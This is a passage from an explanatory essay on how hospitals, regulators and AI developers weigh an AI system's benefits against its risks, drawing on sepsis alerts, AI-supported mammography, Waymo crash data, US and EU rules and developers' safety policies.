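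Measured accuracy also depends on whether a system is judged by each patient's highest score or by every prediction. A nurse receives warnings one at a time, without knowing which will be the patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version had a C index of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. When every prediction was judged separately, the C index was 0.62 and only 4 per cent of the warnings were correct. In the study of four health systems, staff would have had to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

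That study did not measure whether the alert saved lives. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Two systems with evidence of benefit

Few researchers who study sepsis alerts measure whether patients do better. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviews 11 studies, of which only three measured what happened when hospitals used the alerts. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68 per cent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60 per cent without it. Another examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University.

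The TREWS study, published in 2022, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Patients whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die. After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the difference in mortality was 3.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), which is large for a condition that kills so many people.

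*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) notes that nobody randomised how clinicians responded to the alert, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. Suppose clinicians on quiet wards confirm alerts promptly and 12 per cent of their patients die, while clinicians on busy wards confirm them late and 15 per cent die, with the extra deaths caused by a shortage of nurses. Prompt confirmation would then appear to save three lives in every 100 even if it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was, but not for pressures missing from the records.

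The study compared prompt confirmation of alerts with late or absent confirmation in hospitals that all had TREWS, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know how patients would fare without it. The results are better evidence than a C index and strong enough to justify a randomised trial, but they do not show how many lives the tool would save.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* explains that the developers of TREWS worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start and built the tool around their routines. At one community hospital, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. It also helped staff manage treatment for sepsis as well as detect it. These features probably helped TREWS achieve better results than Epic's model, but the two systems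 also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to workflow alone.

The Swedish breast screening trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. Its earlier results showed that radiologists using the AI system found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The main question was whether they would also miss more. To find out, researchers had to wait and count interval cancers, the cancers diagnosed before a woman's next screening.

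*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if its rate was no more than 20 per cent higher than the old one's. The top of the confidence interval, an 18 per cent increase, was just within this limit.

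The trial of AI-supported mammography screening showed that radiologists could do far less reading without a large rise in missed cancers, but news reports overstated the result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12 per cent reduction in cancers diagnosed in the years after screening. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval included no difference, so the trial did not establish a reduction.

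The AI-supported method also had a higher sensitivity, 80.5 per cent against 73.8, with the same specificity of 98.5 per cent. However, some of the extra detections may not have benefited the women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the other 1.2, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The trial would have to follow the women for much longer to show how many cancers belonged to each group, or whether fewer women died.

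Even so, a screening service can weigh this result without agreeing on a value for k, because the new method found more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms and much less work. Most of the reduction in work came from using the scores to decide how many radiologists read each examination. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that only examinations with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists. If two radiologists had read every examination with the same scores, the service might still have found more cancers, but it would have saved little of their time.

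### Testing also carries risk

The Swedish researchers could not have known in advance that the women with only one reader would be safe. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, argue that developers usually consider the harm a finished product might do and overlook the harm of testing it. They express the choice between possible tests as a sum:

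Value of a test = expected information − expected harm − expected cost

The harm can include injury, loss of privacy and unfair treatment, each with its own weight. All three terms in the sum are forecasts, since nobody knows what a test will reveal or whom it will hurt. Gupta and colleagues do not claim that developers can put exact numbers on them. The sum is useful because a team that uses it has to state what it hopes to learn and compare the test with safer ways of learning it.

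The total can also hide who bears the harm. Two tests may have the same expected harm even though one spreads small inconveniences among thousands of volunteers and the other, like Uber's road tests, puts a few strangers in danger. Gupta and colleagues cite Tesla's tests on public roads in California as another case that drew criticism after crashes.

Releasing a product without testing it can harm many more people than testing it would, because everyone then uses the untested product. Narrow testing has a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of 130 medical AI devices that US regulators had approved. The review found that 93 of them, including 54 high-risk devices, had no reported assessment at more than one site. The developers saved money, but patients at other hospitals bore the risk that the devices would work less well for them.

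Staged release lets a developer learn about a system while few people are exposed to it. A hospital can first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. Patients lose little except some privacy, and the hospital learns how many alerts the model would produce and how often they would be right. To learn how staff would respond, the hospital has to let some of them see the alerts, ideally for patients chosen at random, as in the study of 598 emergency patients.

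The size of each stage determines which harms it can uncover. If an alert seriously harms one patient in 20, a pilot with 100 patients has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one case. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 is much harder to find, as the table shows.

| Patients in the stage | Expected number harmed | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
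| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

A small pilot that finds no harm is good evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones. Each larger stage reveals more but puts more people at risk, so the hospital should expand only after examining the results so far. Staff also have to recognise a harm when it happens. Patients with sepsis often die whatever their doctors do, and without a comparison group nobody could tell which deaths the alert had contributed to. If the rare harm would be a disaster, as with an AI agent that can attack other companies' computers, developers cannot wait for the first case and have to rely on simulation, isolation and strict limits on access.

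A stopping rule has to allow for chance too. Suppose Michigan's hospital had decided to switch off the first Epic alert if fewer than 10 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The alert flagged roughly 150 patients a week, of whom about 12 per cent had sepsis. Even if its performance never changed, the weekly figure would fall below 10 per cent about one week in five, while the three-month figure would do so only about once in 500 times. The hospital could use the three-month figure to decide whether to stop and still investigate at once if an alert led to a serious injury.

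The order of the stages matters because some tests become impractical once a system is in use. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to compare the two versions of Epic's model by running both without showing alerts to staff. They could not, because staff at all four health systems already depended on the alert to care for patients.

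## Does this weighing work as a rule for regulators and developers?

A hospital weighing the benefits and risks of a sepsis alert can choose what to compare it with and how many false alarms to accept. A rule for many organisations has to specify who does the weighing, what they compare the system with, and who can overrule them. Governments and AI companies have answered these questions very differently.

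### Rules for US government agencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. An organisation that follows it examines a system's benefits and costs, considers workable non-AI alternatives, and decides whether to go ahead. If the risks are unacceptable, the organisation should stop until it can manage them. However, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, and the framework gives no outsider the power to overrule it.

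In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, made this weighing compulsory for them. Its memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered AI systems whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess each system and could not use it unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. A reviewer who had not helped develop the system had to check that conclusion. In a footnote, OMB also advised agencies to train models on a target that adequately represents the outcome they want, which would have cast doubt on using cost to measure medical need.

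When a system affected people's rights, agencies had to consult the communities concerned and, where practicable, let people choose a human decision instead. They did not have to offer this choice if they used AI solely to detect fraud, so families in a case like the Dutch benefits scandal could have had no right to opt out.

In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* replaced the earlier memorandum and dropped its test of benefits against risks. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems, compare the expected benefits with their existing processes, and document possible harms. A reviewer inside the agency notes any concerns, and a named official then signs to accept the risk, without having to find that the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency must stop using a system if it cannot properly reduce the risks. Agencies no longer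 have to consult affected communities, but they must let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate. The new memorandum also removed the general right to opt out.

The old test was vague. OMB never defined "meaningfully outweigh" or explained how to assess it, so an agency could have made the claim for almost any system. A signature at least shows who made the decision. But OMB encourages agencies to give that decision to officials who are responsible for the programme the system serves, and those officials have a reason to want the system to go ahead. Each agency's chief AI officer has a similar conflict, because the same person promotes AI, oversees compliance and can waive individual requirements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

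### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 divides the work between developers and deployers. The developer of a high-risk system must reduce its risks as far as technically feasible and then judge whether the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable. The Act does not define "acceptable" or specify what the risk should be compared with, and this test does not mention benefits. For most high-risk uses in areas such as hiring and welfare, developers also certify their own compliance.

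Public bodies and some private deployers, including companies that use AI to score borrowers, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They list the people the system may affect, the harms it may cause them, and how those people can complain. They send the results to a national authority but don't need its approval. The authority can later order changes to a system that presents a risk, or order its withdrawal, even if the system complies with the Act.

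These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to uses such as hiring and welfare from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Developers' own policies

Google's AI principles, as revised in February 2025, commit the company to developing and deploying AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The original 2018 version had a similar test, along with a list of uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The revision removed the list. Google does the weighing itself, and the principles don't specify what alternative the AI should be compared with.

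OpenAI and Anthropic have policies for the most dangerous abilities of their models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

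In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

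| Rule | Who weighs | Comparator | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The organisation | Workable alternatives without AI | Nobody outside it |
| OMB, 2024 | The agency | Alternative strategies | A reviewer in the agency |
| OMB, 2025 | An official who accepts the risk | The agency's existing processes | Senior officials in the agency |
| EU AI Act | The developer and some deployers | None named | National authorities |
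| Google's principles | Google | None named | Nobody outside it |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's leaders | A defined level of severe harm and, in some cases, competitors' releases | A committee of its board |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Partly its competitors' progress | Nobody outside it |

Only the EU's rule explicitly lets an outside body overrule the result. The rules differ almost as much in what they compare a system against. The National Fair Housing Alliance found that existing assessments often made it hard to tell whether a system improved on the status quo, and a rule that names no comparator lets the assessor choose one that is easy to beat.

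### Automated driving as a test

Road safety suits this kind of rule unusually well. Crashes are common enough to count, people broadly agree that they are bad, and human driving is the obvious comparison. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister proposed that the state should license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission called this "a positive balance of risks".

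Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, publishes the largest set of figures for such a comparison. Its latest update, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported in June, covers 220.6 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to March 2026. The table gives the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the number Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault.

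| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | −94% | −83% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | −82% | −77% to −86% |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% | −84% to −97% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated using the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, as if the human figures were exact. They therefore allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for mistakes in the comparison.

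Waymo's researchers calculated human crash rates from police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy streets have more crashes. They could not adjust for the time of day.

People do not report every crash to the police, so the researchers also assumed that 32 per cent of human injury crashes were missing from the records. This raises the human rate from about 2.66 to 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.71, which is 82 per cent lower. Without the adjustment, it would still be 73 per cent lower, so the conclusion does not depend on the adjustment. The researchers made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.

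The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

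Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The study is independent, but it relies on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

On this evidence, Waymo's cars meet the German requirement on the kinds of streets where they drive. The figures don't show whether they cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of US drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5 per cent chance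 of none. A regulator who required such proof before allowing any cars on the road would never get it, because the cars have to drive those miles on the road.

The average also leaves out how crashes happen. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. A fleet can also fail in ways that a person rarely would, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road after hitting her. Thousands of cars that run the same software may also share a fault that the miles driven so far have not revealed.

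Even "human drivers" is an ambiguous benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets the standard at safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers. Suppose the average driver has 10 crashes per million miles, and impaired drivers account for 40 per cent of the crashes but only 10 per cent of the miles. Everyone else has about 6.7 crashes per million miles. A car with 8 would pass the German test but fail the British one, while a car that reduced crashes by as much as Waymo's would pass both.

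### Gains and harms fall on different people

A total can improve while some people become worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would injure 40 occupants and 20 pedestrians. Injuries would fall from 100 to 60, but twice as many pedestrians would get hurt. Economists sometimes justify such a change by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but if nobody actually pays the pedestrians, they are still worse off.

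Regulators can answer much of this objection by making the comparison separately for each group and refusing a licence if any group does worse. Waymo's cars would pass for the groups it reports. Injury crashes fell by 84 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and by more for pedestrians. The German commission adopted a similar principle when it wrote that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

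A regulator that divides people into enough groups will find one that seems worse off by chance, which may be all that happened in Austin. So it should choose the groups beforehand and ask for enough data on each. This slows approval, and people suffer avoidable injuries in the meantime.

### Some rights should not be traded

A welfare office might catch more fraud if it read every claimant's private messages. Many people would object no matter how much money this saved, because they regard privacy as a right that shouldn't be weighed against such gains.

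Lawmakers can respond by setting limits first and letting organisations weigh benefits and risks only within them. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, however large a benefit a company can show. Similarly, the German commission ruled out programming cars to choose between victims by age or sex, but accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries in general. Such programming lowers everyone's risk without anyone deciding in advance whose life matters less.

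Fixed limits can't replace weighing altogether, because rights conflict. An agency may need data on people's race to find out whether a model discriminates, but collecting it intrudes on their privacy. Wa Nkongolo lists privacy and equity among the values whose conflicts technical fixes cannot settle. EU law allows governments to limit most rights, but only if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. This test still involves weighing, but the organisation that wants to limit the right has to justify doing so.

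### Rare catastrophes have no reliable probability

Suppose an AI model would save 100 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but might help somebody start an epidemic that would kill a million people. If the chance of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, far more than the model saves. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 10 lives a year, and the model is worth having. Nobody has data that could show which probability is right, so the calculation can support either decision.

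This is a good reason for developers to use thresholds such as OpenAI's. If tests suggest that a model could help with a severe attack, the company has to add safeguards without first estimating how likely the attack is. Under a voluntary policy, the company still decides where the threshold lies and which safeguards are enough.

Competition weakens such thresholds. Suppose criminals gain a dangerous ability as soon as any one of three companies releases it. Each company can argue that the others will release it anyway, so its own release adds almost no risk. If all three reason this way, criminals get an ability they would not have had if all three had waited. OpenAI's clause about competitors and Anthropic's condition about its lead both allow some of this reasoning. A company may reasonably fear that pausing alone would achieve nothing, but that fear is a reason to have a regulator that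 can bind all three.

Where harm is irreversible, regulators can also ask for more caution than the expected loss suggests. A company that delays a model can still release it later, but it cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Delay can cause irreversible harm too. If average human drivers had covered Waymo's 220.6 million miles, they would have had about 47 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than Waymo's cars did. The case for caution is strongest when the possible harm is much larger than anything people lose by waiting, as with the epidemic, and much weaker for a taxi service that can expand gradually.

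### The assessor profits from approval

A developer earns nothing from a product it decides not to release, and a manager who has promised savings from a new system will not want to cancel it. Either can produce a favourable assessment without lying, by comparing the system with a weak alternative or testing it where it does well.

Outside checks help if outsiders can get the data. IIHS confirmed Waymo's reduction in injury crashes and also found problems that the company had no reason to publicise, such as the small difference in San Francisco. But it first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records from the federal crash database, and it had no mileage data for Waymo's competitors. A law requiring every operator to report its mileage would cost little and let anyone repeat the comparison.

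Auditors can also have conflicts of interest, since a company that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the company for the work. Inspectors general in US agencies already provide a check from outside the programme. The Small Business Administration, which supports small companies, had listed no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026 its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

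### Refusal is seldom a real option

A pedestrian cannot opt out of sharing the road with automated cars, and a parent who needs childcare benefits cannot choose another government. Rules can give these people influence in other ways, such as a say before deployment, notice that a model contributed to a decision, and an appeal to someone who can reverse it. With some exceptions, the 2024 US memorandum required all of these for systems that affected rights. The 2025 version kept human review and appeals.

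Organisations may also find it hard to reject a system. By the time they assess it, they have often paid for it, and staff may already depend on it. The assessment then becomes a list of safeguards to add, and nobody seriously considers doing without the system. The US rules have produced some evidence on whether this happens in practice.

### Have assessments stopped or changed anything?

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact systems comply with the new memorandum or stop using them. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported its safeguards for 90 high-impact systems in use, and either retired four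 others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two of Microsoft's Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. Some of these changes may have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. NASA's case is harder to defend, because the agency told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

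The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had used a licence plate tool since September 2025. In the new inventory, ICE relabelled the tool as a pilot and deleted the entries about its safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt from most of the requirements. ICE also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding while they waited for a decision from one to five. It gave no reason, so the score may have failed its assessment or been of little use.

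In hiring, much depends on how "high-impact" is defined. The memorandum presumes that software for screening job applicants is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside this category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. An agency could read this as exempting a tool like the hiring filter as long as a recruiter makes the final choice. But people often followed biased recommendations in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, so leaving the final choice to a recruiter may change little.

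Agencies across the government reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and had retired roughly 9 per cent of them, or more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But agencies retire software for many reasons, including cost and poor performance. To show what the assessments achieved, agencies would have to record why they retired each system and what the assessor had recommended.

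Many restrictions come only after something has gone wrong. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found that 6,893 described a response. They had to add categories to an existing list of safeguards to cover what organisations and authorities did, such as restricting a system, taking legal action and denying the problem. These new categories made up about 40 per cent of all the labels they assigned. They counted articles rather than incidents, so widely reported incidents count for more, and they used a language model to extract the responses.

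Developers' assessments have changed some releases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and extra filters meant to keep it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring these protections. A month earlier, however, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o despite its expert testers' unease.

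Amsterdam's pilot, which compared a welfare model with the city's caseworkers, remains the clearest case of an assessment that ended a project. The 2025 US memorandum also calls for a comparison with existing processes, but it exempts limited pilots, so an agency could run a trial like Amsterdam's without having to make that comparison.
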